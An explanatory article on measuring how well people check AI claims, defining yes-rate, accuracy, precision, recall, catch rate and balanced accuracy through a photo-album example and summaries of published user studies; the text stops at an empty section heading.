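# Measuring how well people verify AI answers: accuracy, normalised accuracy, yes-rate and precision

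## The task of accepting or rejecting an AI's claim

AI systems produce answers, labels and recommendations faster than anyone can redo the work behind them, so more and more people have to check them. Often the checker either accepts or rejects each one. For example, a researcher who used a language model to extract details from fifty papers goes through the resulting table, keeping some entries and deleting others. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, note that after well-publicised misconduct with AI tools in the legal sector, policies emerged that make users responsible for the accuracy of what the AI generates.

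Experiments that test how well people check an AI's claims are simple to run but harder to score. There are half a dozen reasonable ways to turn a person's yes and no answers into a percentage, and the same person can look careful on one measure and careless on another.

For example, a photo app sorts old family snapshots by who is in them. It puts a picture into an album called "Anna" and displays the question "Is this Anna?" The owner taps yes or no. Anna had a sister who looked a lot like her, so both the app and the owner make mistakes. Anna's mother wrote names on the backs of the prints, so an experimenter with the prints can check who was right.

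This is a *verification task*, in which a person accepts or rejects an AI's claim and the experimenter knows whether the claim is true. A claim is *correct* if it is true and *wrong* if it is false. Without the names on the prints, the experimenter could count how often the owner agrees with the app, but not how often the owner is right to agree.

Researchers often create the wrong claims themselves. Irons and colleagues, at the Australian research organisation CSIRO, showed participants details that a language model had extracted from popular-science articles. The model had got all fifteen details right, so the researchers prompted it again for "plausible but incorrect answers" and mixed those in, until on average 30% of what participants saw was wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the study's location was given as either Scotland, which is correct, or Alberta,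 Canada, which isn't. An error rate set this way may be unrelated to how often the AI errs in ordinary use.

### Four counts and the measures they give

Suppose the photo app claims that each of 20 pictures shows Anna. Twelve do, and eight show her sister. The owner says yes to ten of the twelve and five of the eight.

| | Claim is correct | Claim is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner accepts ("yes") | *a* = 10 | *b* = 5 | 15 |
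| Owner rejects ("no") | *c* = 2 | *d* = 3 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | *n* = 20 |

All the basic measures come out of this table.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | Share of the AI's claims that are correct | (*a* + *c*) / *n* | 12/20 = 60% |
| Yes-rate, Y | Share of all claims that the person accepts | (*a* + *b*) / *n* | 15/20 = 75% |
| Accuracy, A | Share of all decisions that are right | (*a* + *d*) / *n* | 13/20 = 65% |
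| Precision, P | Share of acceptances that were of correct claims | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 10/15 = 66.7% |
| Recall, H | Share of correct claims that the person accepts | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 10/12 = 83.3% |
| False acceptance rate, F | Share of wrong claims that the person accepts | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Catch rate, 1 − F | Share of wrong claims that the person rejects | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | 3/8 = 37.5% |

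Y and A both divide by all 20 claims, but Y counts every yes, whether or not the claim is true. Precision uses the top row, where ten of the 15 pictures the owner accepted belonged in the album. Recall uses the first column, where the owner accepted ten of the twelve genuine pictures of Anna. Precision and recall are easy to mix up because they have the same numerator but different denominators. F and the catch rate both divide by the eight wrong claims in the second column, and they always add up to 100%.

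H and F describe how the owner treats each kind of claim. The other measures of her replies depend on π as well:

$$Y = \pi H + (1-\pi)F, \qquad A = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F), \qquad P = \frac{\pi H}{Y}$$

The yes-rate is then 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.75, as it should be. Y, A and P can therefore all change when the app gets better or worse, even if the owner treats correct and wrong claims exactly as before. For this reason, many experimenters fix π at 50%, which makes a *balanced set*.

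A useful comparison is an imaginary *always-agree user*, who taps yes every time without looking. On the 20 photos, her yes-rate and recall are both 100%, her accuracy and precision both equal the base rate of 60%, and she catches no errors.

The yes-rate is also called the agreement rate or acceptance rate. In signal detection theory, a psychological theory of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate when "yes, the AI is right" counts as the positive response.

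### Two meanings of "false positive"

When the app labels a picture of the sister as Anna, the app makes a false positive. If the owner then taps yes, she makes one too. If she taps no, the picture is still a false positive for the app but a true negative for her. In the table above, the app has eight false positives and the owner has five, so a reader who doesn't know whose errors an author is counting may get the wrong number.

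Published studies use both meanings. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, asked people to check the film genres that a classifier had predicted, and a "false positive" there is a film with at least one wrong genre, whatever the participant went on to decide. Compare Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, who had people judge a language model's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their false positives are the answers that a participant judged correct and that were in fact wrong, so the term belongs to the person. (They also report "false trust", the share of a person's acceptances that were of wrong answers. It is 1 − P under another name.)

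Signal detection terms can also mislead, because papers differ in which response they count as positive. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a hit is an acceptance of correct advice and a false alarm is an acceptance of incorrect advice, so the two rates match H and F. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which had language models rather than people audit another assistant's recommendations, counts a rejection as the positive response. A hit is then a caught error, and the table above lists the paper's pooled hit rate of 99.3% (when the recommendation came with no account of how the assistant reached it) as the catch rate. A false alarm is a rejection of correct work. In the worst-affected model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the assistant's account of its own checking grew more detailed, which means that H fell from 42% to 4%. Anyone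 who read that false-alarm rate as F would conclude that the model had started accepting nearly all incorrect recommendations, when it had actually started rejecting nearly all correct ones.

The plain terms avoid all this. "Correct claim" and "wrong claim" describe the AI's side, and "accept" and "reject" describe the person's.

### Errors the person never sees

The app only claims that a picture shows Anna, so the owner never judges the pictures of her that it misses. Suppose the collection holds 24 pictures of Anna and the app found 12. The owner accepted ten of those 12, so her recall is 83.3%, but the finished album has only ten of the 24, or 42%. Even if she had made no mistakes, the album would have had only 50%.

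So these measures cover part of what the person and the AI achieve together, and sometimes the smaller part. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its system accepts every case that scores above an upper threshold, rejects every case below a lower one, and passes the uncertain middle to a human reviewer. The framework assumes that the reviewer never errs, so the reviewer's own accuracy would be 100%. The team still has false negatives, all from positive cases that scored below the lower threshold, and false positives from the automatic acceptances.

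*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In its central setting, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so about 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. Better reviewers could raise that to 80% at most. When the AI flags only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if staff review only the flagged cases, and 25 reach it if ordinary review continues alongside. With perfect detection, the counts are 21 and 27. Ordinary review helps because staff can find errors in cases the AI never flagged, which a score based only on flagged cases would not measure.

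The blind spot is narrower when the AI makes a claim whichever way it decides. In some of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, an AI sorts reviews of beers or books into positive and negative. Both labels are claims, so the person sees a positive review that the AI has wrongly marked as negative and can overrule the label.

### The film-genre study of 2021

Qu and colleagues are the source of the set of measures used below: accuracy, normalised accuracy, yes-rate, precision and recall. They studied faceted search, in which a user narrows a collection by ticking values such as a topic or a genre. If a machine assigned those values, some of the results won't belong, and the user has to notice them.

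The researchers built a simple AI from 16 logistic-regression classifiers, one per genre. Each classifier used the words of a plot summary to estimate the probability that the film belonged to its genre, and the AI assigned the film every genre whose probability exceeded 0.5. The classifiers' F1 scores (the harmonic mean of a classifier's precision and recall) were between 0.51 and 0.75 for twelve genres and between 0.25 and 0.44 for the other four, World Cinema, Fantasy, Mystery and Period Piece. Applying this study's percentages to people checking a current language model would be a mistake. The same measures can still be used, because calculating them requires only a claim, a reply and the truth. Palod and colleagues compute the same accuracy, precision and recall for people judging the answers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

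Each participant read a plot summary with two or three predicted genres and said whether the film belonged to all of them, so a single wrong genre made the claim wrong. The correct genres came from the labels in an existing dataset of Wikipedia plot summaries.

The 200 participants were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each judged 40 films in four sequences of ten, and every sequence had five correct claims and five wrong ones. The researchers warned participants that the system sometimes makes mistakes but didn't tell them the proportion. They also discarded the work of 20 people from a first round whose median time was 12 seconds or less per film, and recruited again for those places. (The eventual average was about 45 seconds.)

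Each of the four sequences came with a different interface:

- **Baseline:** the plot summary and the predicted genres, with no further help.
- **Confidence values:** the same, plus a coloured bar for each genre with the classifier's probability.
- **Highlighted sentences:** the baseline, plus a button for each genre that coloured the sentences in the summary by how strongly they pointed to that genre. The researchers got these strengths by running the genre's classifier on each sentence separately.
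- **Both:** confidence values and highlighted sentences together.

The researchers divided 2,000 films into 50 batches of 40 and gave each batch to four workers. All four saw the films in the same order but used a different interface for each sequence of ten. The order of the interfaces rotated among the workers in a Latin square, an arrangement in which every interface appears once in every position. Each sequence was therefore judged once with each interface, so that hard films and tired workers would not put any one interface at a disadvantage. The workers made 8,000 decisions in total, 2,000 with each interface.

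Normalised accuracy depends on those groups of four. For each sequence, the researchers rescaled the four judges' accuracies so that the lowest became 0% and the highest 100%. They did this to allow for the difficulty of the films.

The even split between correct and wrong claims was also deliberate. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) kept it in a follow-up study, *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, which had 30 participants and used medical articles. They explained that with an even split, a person who always agrees or always disagrees gets exactly 50%, so higher accuracy has to come from correct decisions. They acknowledged that a good system in real life would probably present more correct claims than wrong ones.

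These are the 2021 results, in percent:

| Interface | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Yes-rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.7 | 45.5 | 73.3 | 55.9 | 81.0 |
| Confidence values | 57.7 | 43.1 | 74.3 | 55.3 | 82.0 |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4 | 50.5 | 69.7 | 58.1 | 80.0 |
| Both | 62.2 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 59.7 | 83.1 |

The interface had a statistically significant effect on every measure except recall. Only half the claims were correct, but participants accepted more than half under all four interfaces. The table has no column for F or the catch rate, but on a balanced set both can be calculated from the yes-rate and recall.

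The researchers computed scores for each ten-film sequence, then averaged them to get the numbers in the table. For accuracy, yes-rate and recall, this gives the same result as pooling all the answers, because the denominators are the same in every sequence (ten, ten and five). The three columns are consistent with each other. A + Y equals (2*a* + *b* + *d*) / *n*, which on a balanced set is H plus 50 percentage points. In the baseline row, 57.7 + 73.3 = 131.0, which equals 81.0 + 50, and the other rows agree to within a tenth of a point.

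Precision behaves differently because its denominator, the number of times a person said yes, varies. Pooling the baseline decisions gives about 810 acceptances of correct claims out of some 1,466 acceptances, a precision of 55.3%, compared with 55.9% in the table. With both aids, the pooled precision is 58.5%, compared with 59.7% in the table. The table's figures are averaged by sequence, which gives equal weight to a participant who said yes three times and one who said yes ten times. The gap is small here, but it is as large as some of the differences between interfaces, so it matters which average a study reports.

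## Yes-rate: how often people agree

The yes-rate (Y) depends only on a person's replies, so the photo app could calculate it without anyone turning over a print to check the answer. This makes it the easiest measure to collect, but it also means the yes-rate contains no information about whether the AI's answers are true.

The owner's yes-rate on the 20 photos above was 75%, and 13 of her decisions were right. With the same yes-rate, she could have made 17 right decisions by accepting all twelve pictures of Anna and three of the sister, or only seven by accepting seven pictures of Anna and all eight of the sister.

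### Three people with the same photos

Now suppose the set is balanced, with ten pictures of Anna and ten of her sister. One person recognises Anna every time, another flips a coin for each picture, and the third is the user who always agrees.

| Person | Pictures of Anna accepted | Pictures of the sister accepted | Yes-rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 20 |
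| Coin-flipper (on average) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Always-agree user | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 10 |

The yes-rate distinguishes the always-agree user from the other two, but not the perfect judge from the coin. Someone who mixed up the two sisters in all 20 pictures, and so got every one wrong, would also have a yes-rate of 50%.

A perfect judge accepts every correct claim and nothing else, so her yes-rate always equals the base rate (π). The reverse doesn't hold. In the notation of the four-cell table,

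$$Y - \pi = \frac{(a+b)-(a+c)}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

where *b* counts the wrong claims that the person accepts and *c* the correct claims that she rejects. The yes-rate therefore equals the base rate whenever the two kinds of mistake are equally common. The perfect judge makes none of either, the coin-flipper makes about five of each, and the person who mixes up the sisters makes ten of each.

The gap between the yes-rate and the base rate is the smallest share of decisions that can be wrong. If people say yes to 58% of the answers in a balanced set, at least 8% of their decisions are wrong. The true share could be much higher, as the next study illustrates.

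### Why people agree by default

In their 2023 laboratory study, Qu and colleagues had 30 people check topic labels on medical research articles. Participants read each article's title and abstract and said whether it was about the labelled topic, such as mortality in COVID-19. All had or were studying for a graduate degree in science or technology, but only eight had a background in biomedical science. Each person judged twelve articles without help and twelve while seeing the classifier's confidence and highlighted sentences. Six labels in each set of twelve were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

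Participants said yes 58.3% of the time without the aids and 58.6% with them. Both rates are only slightly above the 50% of labels that were correct, but they include many wrong labels. Without the aids, participants accepted 68.3% of the correct labels. Since the yes-rate on a balanced set is the average of the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels, they must have accepted 48.3% of the wrong ones, or about three of the six in each sequence. With the aids, they accepted 71.7% of the correct labels and about 45.5% of the wrong ones.

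Accuracy was 60.0% without the aids and 63.1% with them. Neither this difference nor any other difference in how well people judged was statistically significant, though with 360 decisions per interface, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of three points. With the aids, people's average ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 3.70 to 5.17 for confidence and from 3.28 to 5.33 for how well they could understand the system's predictions. They also took longer, 120 seconds per article instead of 105.

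Afterwards, the researchers showed participants some of their own right and wrong decisions and asked how they had reached them. Participants had given the system the "benefit of the doubt" and assumed that it was more accurate than it was. Someone who expects a working product to be right most of the time has a reason to lean towards yes, and nobody had told these participants that half the labels were wrong. They agreed too often for this set of labels, but the same tendency might not be excessive with the systems they normally use.

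Another reason is that a yes needs less evidence than a no. All 30 participants looked for keywords, and one relevant word in an abstract can seem enough to support a label. To reject a label with confidence, participants wanted solid evidence that the article was about something else, or an understanding of what had gone wrong. One participant, given an article labelled as being about surgery within COVID-19, felt sure about rejecting the label only after noticing that the article was about teaching surgeons online during the pandemic.

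Looking for keywords also led people to make the same mistakes as the classifier, which counted words and ignored their context. People who use the same shortcut as the AI they are checking will tend to agree with it when the shortcut fails. For example, an article about interviews with suicide survivors had the wrong label "mortality", and some participants accepted it because the article mentioned death. In other abstracts, the relevant words appeared only in a sentence about future research.

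Some participants also skipped unfamiliar terms to save time. A few said that when they were completely unsure, they followed the confidence value or the highlighting instead of guessing. The aids sometimes led people to answer no, too. Two participants rejected correct labels only because the displayed confidence was close to 60%.

### Explanations increase agreement with right and wrong claims

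Developers often add explanations in the hope that users will reject a claim when its explanation makes no sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 100 crowd workers per condition. The tasks were sorting beer and book reviews into positive and negative, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people managed alone.

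Participants gave their own answer after seeing the AI's, so agreement means giving the same answer. In one condition they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. In others they also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words for the AI's chosen answer. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

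On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because a review has only two possible labels, these are changes in H and in the catch rate for the reviews, where participants accepted more correct answers and also more wrong ones. The logic questions had four options, so a person could reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one, which makes accuracy on those cases lower than the catch rate. Accepting one more correct answer and one more wrong answer leaves a person's accuracy unchanged, which is how the overall result could stay flat.

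Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce agreement where it was most likely to be a mistake. When the AI's confidence was below about 89%, the interface highlighted evidence for the opposite answer too. People agreed less with these uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 uncertain answers in each set of 50 reviews. A person who simply became more reluctant to agree would therefore have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

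### Experts who could question the classifier

People may need to be able to investigate a claim, not just read an explanation of it. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 machine-learning experts, who accepted or rejected the species a classifier predicted for birds in photographs. The researchers selected 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions.

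In the static version, participants saw five similar pictures of the predicted species, with lines linking the matching parts. In the interactive version, they could also choose which patches of the photo the classifier should use and watch whether its prediction changed. Participants did this about twice per photo. Across 1,400 decisions, the results were nearly identical:

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
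|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 85.2% | 60.1% | 72.7% |
| Interactive | 86.8% | 59.4% | 73.6% |

The participants accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions under both versions. On an evenly split set, these figures correspond to yes-rates of about 63% and 64%. The experts did much better than the graduate students did with the medical labels, although their yes-rate was further from the ideal 50%. They accepted far more of the correct claims (85% compared with 68%) and somewhat fewer of the wrong ones (40% compared with 48%). Birds and medical abstracts are different tasks, so the two groups can't be compared fairly, but the results illustrate that a group can judge better even when its yes-rate is further from the base rate.

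The interactive version also gave people a new reason to agree with the classifier when its prediction stayed the same after they redirected it. Participants accepted a correct original prediction 90.8% of the time when the classifier repeated it and 75.2% of the time when the prediction changed. They rejected a wrong original prediction 52.6% of the time when the classifier repeated it, compared with 62.1% when it changed to another wrong species and 65.4% when it changed to the right one. People treated repetition as a sign that an answer was correct, although a classifier can also repeat its mistakes.

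### An acceptance rate above the benchmark

Irons and colleagues compared three ways of helping people check details that a language model had extracted from articles, with 54 participants in each group. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third read an explanation by a language model. The researchers had asked that model to justify the answer, but it produced reasons for rejecting some wrong answers. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct.

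The benchmark for acceptance was 70%, the average share of answers that were correct. The group with the full article accepted 71.5% of answers. The group with passages accepted 64.7%, significantly below the benchmark, and the group with explanations accepted 86.5%, significantly above it. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

The researchers reported that people with the explanations did much worse on the wrong answers than either of the other groups. The size of the difference can be estimated from the yes-rate and accuracy. Subtracting the formula for Y from the formula for A and rearranging gives

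$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{A-Y}{1-\pi}\right)$$

For the owner of the photo app, with A = 0.65, Y = 0.75 and π = 0.6, this gives F = 0.625, as in the table at the start. Applying it to the three groups, and assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each were wrong, gives the estimates in the last two columns:

| Supporting information | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers rejected (estimate) |
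|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Language-model explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

People given the explanation were five points less accurate than people given the full article, but their catch rate was about 33 points lower. Only 30% of the answers were wrong, so a point of catch rate affects accuracy less than a point of recall. People with the explanation also accepted more of the correct answers, which offset about half of the accuracy they lost by missing more errors.

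The 70% benchmark is less helpful for comparing the other two groups. The group with the full article does best by this standard because its yes-rate was closest to 70%, but it still missed about a quarter of the errors. The group with passages probably caught slightly more errors, even though it relied too little on the AI by the same standard. Its yes-rate was lower mostly because people rejected correct answers.

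The explanations affected acceptance most when the answers were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, acceptance varied much less between the groups. People with explanations were also the quickest, taking 25 seconds over a correct judgement, compared with 46 seconds for people with the full article. They trusted the AI more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1), even though all three groups trusted their supporting information about equally. Across all participants, people who trusted the AI more accepted more answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Participants rated their trust after the task, so the correlation can't show whether trust led them to accept more answers or the reverse.

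### When every yes is a mistake

The yes-rate measures error directly in experiments where every claim is wrong. The base rate is then zero, so Y equals F, and a perfect judge never says yes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in the third of its four experiments. The 420 students who remained after exclusions answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then got advice on five of them from an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.5. The fifth was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the other answer, so students who agreed gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

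Students agreed with the assistant 29% of the time. The rate was 42% when they had a conversation with it and 17% when it only stated an answer. The 29% is an error rate on questions that the students had already got right, whereas the same yes-rate on a balanced set would suggest that they were rather suspicious.

The assistant's record on the first four questions mattered only if students learned the correct answer after each one. These are the rates at which students in conversation accepted the final, wrong claim:

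| | Assistant right on all four earlier questions | Assistant wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students became much warier of an assistant that had repeatedly given them wrong answers. They also became more willing to believe one that had always been right. This is sensible in general, but it led two thirds of them to accept a wrong answer on this question. Without feedback, students were no warier of the assistant that had been wrong four times. The ten-point gap in the second row was not statistically significant.

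Agreement can't be read this way in the first two experiments, where the assistant's final claim was true for about half the students. In the first experiment, 79% of students switched to the assistant's answer. Jones and colleagues found that students switched in 76% of cases when the assistant was right and in 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. Students answered 51% of these questions correctly before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

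A yes-rate depends on how much people already know about the claims, as well as on how ready they are to agree. The first experiment used questions on which students had little confidence, 21% on average, and the third used the ones they were surest about. The difference between 79% and 29% therefore doesn't show that students in the third experiment were more careful.

### Disagreeing with good advice

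People aren't always inclined to agree with the AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. With each account, participants saw a verdict they believed came from a lie-detecting AI. The researchers had generated the verdicts themselves, to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told participants which accuracy applied.

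The AI's verdict and the participant's reply were both positions on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, so the study has no yes-rate. It measures how far participants moved away from the verdict. When the AI called an account a lie, participants placed the slider an average of 19.4 points out of 100 closer to the truthful end than the AI had. When the AI called an account truthful, they moved an average of only 5.3 points the other way. They moved further from accusations when the AI had low accuracy, but they still moved 17 points away from the accurate AI's accusations.

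Participants also ended up further from verdicts that the AI gave with more confidence. The scale itself may explain part of this, because someone who ignored the AI and left the slider in the middle would be about 45 points from a very confident verdict and about five from an undecided one. The growing distance is therefore weak evidence that the AI's confidence put people off.

The evidence that people wasted good advice is stronger. It comes from AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. If they had only toned down every verdict by the same proportion, the order of the accounts would not have changed, and neither would the AUC. They must therefore have replaced some good verdicts with worse ones. People who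 saw the inaccurate AI's verdicts scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54.

Loconte and colleagues suggest two reasons for the resistance. People tend to assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and a false accusation has negative social consequences. Participants also overrated people's ability to detect lies, and those who thought they were better at it than the AI moved further from its verdicts, though this link was modest.

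Giving the AI the benefit of the doubt in the medical study meant saying yes, whereas giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt here meant disagreeing with the AI whenever it accused the speaker of lying. A low yes-rate is therefore not a sign of careful checking, and neither is a high one. An experimenter testing a lie detector would need to count agreement with "true" and agreement with "lie" separately, because a single yes-rate would mix the two.

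### What the yes-rate is good for

In their 2023 paper, Qu and colleagues use the yes-rate to compare people's tendency to agree under different interfaces, and state that it doesn't measure performance. It works well for this comparison because when two groups judge the same claims, the base rate is the same for both, so a large difference in yes-rate has to come from how people respond. In the study of extracted details, the yes-rate differed by 22 points between passages and explanations while accuracy differed by only two, so an experimenter looking only at accuracy would have missed the change.

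The yes-rate doesn't show whether such a change is good, because the extra acceptances could be of correct claims, wrong claims or both. To find out, acceptances of correct and wrong claims have to be counted separately. These can also change while the yes-rate stays about the same. In the medical study, the yes-rate rose by only 0.3 points when the aids appeared, but acceptance of correct labels rose by 3.4 points and acceptance of wrong labels fell by about 2.8. Those changes were too small to rule out chance, but a real improvement of the same form would also barely change the yes-rate. In the 2021 film study, people's yes-rates of 70 to 75% were informative only when compared with the known base rate of 50%.

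Outside the laboratory, a company usually knows which AI answers users approved but not which were correct. Suppose the maker of the photo app announces that users approve 90% of its labels. Of every 1,000 labels, 900 might be correct, with users approving all of those and rejecting the other 100. Or only 600 might be correct, with users approving 570 of them and 330 of the 400 wrong ones. The approval rate is 90% in both cases, but in the second, users catch fewer than one in five errors. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the company would have to check a random sample of the labels, including some that users approved, against the names on the backs of the prints.

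## Accuracy and normalised accuracy: how often people are right

Once the company has checked a sample of labels against the prints, it can work out its users' accuracy (A), which is how often they were right. Accuracy depends on how users treat each kind of claim and how many of each kind they see.

Of *n* claims, π*n* are correct, and the person accepts a share H of these. The other (1 − π)*n* are wrong, and she rejects a share 1 − F of these. Adding up the right decisions and dividing by *n* gives

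$$A = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of recall and the catch rate, and the weights depend on how often the AI is right. Recall counts one and a half times as much as the catch rate when the AI is right 60% of the time, and nine times as much when it is right 90% of the time.

### What people score without looking

Suppose someone ignores the photos and says yes to a random share *q* of the claims. They are equally likely to say yes to correct and wrong claims, so H and F both equal *q*, and their accuracy is π*q* + (1 − π)(1 − *q*). On a balanced set this is 50% for any *q*, so always agreeing (*q* = 1), always disagreeing (*q* = 0) and tossing a coin (*q* = 0.5) all score the same.

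On other sets, the three strategies score differently. With the owner's 20 photos, always disagreeing scores 40%, flipping a coin 50% and always agreeing 60%. The AI alone would also score 60%, because a user who always agrees accepts every claim it makes, including the wrong ones.

The owner's 65% looks less impressive next to that 60%. In the notation of the four-cell table,

$$A - \pi = \frac{d-c}{n}$$

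where *d* counts the errors she catches and *c* the correct claims she rejects. Every error caught gains one right decision compared with always agreeing, and every correct claim rejected loses one. The owner caught three pictures of the sister and threw out two of Anna, so all her checking improved the album by one photo.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

If a set isn't balanced, an experimenter can still give the two kinds of claim equal weight by averaging recall and the catch rate. The result is *balanced accuracy*:

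$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{H + (1-F)}{2}$$

*Youden's J* contains the same information on a different scale. It is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

$$J = H - F = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for anyone who agrees equally often with correct and wrong claims, including the always-agree user. It is −1 for the person who mixed up the sisters in every picture. The owner has a J of 0.833 − 0.625 = 0.21 and a balanced accuracy of 60.4%. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when a set has equal numbers of correct and wrong claims.

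The two measures can rank people differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to choose a judge, human or AI, to label a language model's responses. In one example, two judges label 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B finds 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). A judge who never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 92%, higher than either judge's.

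Collot and colleagues call Judge A the better one because they want to compare how often different models break the rules, and J determines how much of a real difference between models shows up in a judge's labels. The same applies to the yes-rate, which can be written as Y = F + Jπ. When the AI improves, the yes-rate rises by only J times the improvement, provided the person still accepts correct and wrong claims at the same rates as before. If the photo app went from 60% correct to 80% correct, the owner's yes-rate would rise only from 75% to 79%, so a company that tracked only approval rates would hardly notice the improvement.

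In the study of extracted details by Irons and colleagues, the group with explanations was only five points less accurate than the group with the full article. But using the recall and catch rates estimated earlier, balanced accuracy was about 69% for the group with explanations and about 82% for both the group with the full article and the group with passages.

Equal weights are still a choice. Judge A makes 153 mistakes in 1,000 responses and Judge B makes 105, so someone who considers every mistake equally bad should prefer Judge B. Accuracy is the right measure for predicting how many decisions people will get right with a particular AI in a particular setting. Balanced accuracy and J are better for comparing people who saw different proportions of wrong claims.

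### The AI alone and the person alone

An accuracy of 73% is hard to interpret without a comparison. When a person works with an AI, the natural comparisons are the accuracy of the AI alone and the accuracy of the person alone. If either one alone is more accurate than the pair, removing the other would produce more right answers.

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured both. The researchers recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or stalled. After some practice, each player judged 40 videos alone. They then practised more and judged another 40 with recommendations from a simulated assistant that was right exactly 75% of the time. The researchers swapped the two sets of videos between players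 so that neither stage had harder videos.

Three quarters of the assistant's claims were correct, so the set isn't balanced in the sense used here, even though half the vessels were stalled. A player who tossed a coin would score 50% on average, and one who always agreed would score 75%.

Players were right 66% of the time alone and 73% with the assistant. They improved significantly, but on average they would have done slightly better by agreeing with everything. The average covers very different players, whom the researchers divided into three groups by their accuracy alone:

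| Players | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (16 people) | 51% | 67% | 77% | 36% |
| Middle (33) | 68% | 74% | 77% | 60% |
| High (9) | 88% | 88% | 91% | 80% |

Inkpen and colleagues report agreement as a share of all videos, so an ideal player agrees on 75% and disagrees on 25%. Dividing their figures by 75 and 25 gives the recall and catch rate in the last two columns. The low and middle groups accepted correct recommendations equally often, but the middle group was more accurate because it caught more of the assistant's errors. The low and high groups had almost identical yes-rates, 74% and 73%, although their accuracies were 21 points apart.

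The low group gained most from the assistant and the high group gained nothing, but some of this pattern may be luck. When researchers pick out the lowest scorers on one test, they pick some people who had a bad day and will do better next time. The first practice round offers a rough check because it came before the test used for sorting. The low group scored 53% in it, so bad luck explains little of their 16-point gain. The high group scored 83%, which suggests that the 88% was partly good luck and that the assistant may have helped them a little after all. (The practice round had only 20 videos, and players saw the correct answer after each.)

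The assistant's accuracy alone didn't determine how useful it was. Inkpen and colleagues made three versions, each right 75% of the time. One made nine of its ten mistakes by missing stalls, another made nine of ten by reporting stalls in flowing vessels, and the third made five of each. Players with the version that reported too many stalls accepted 32% of its wrong recommendations and reached 77% accuracy. Players with the version that missed stalls accepted 52% and reached 72%. This is probably because players working alone recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so they could see when the assistant had wrongly reported a stall. Players' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three versions overall, but it did within the middle group.

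### When the experimenter sets the AI's accuracy

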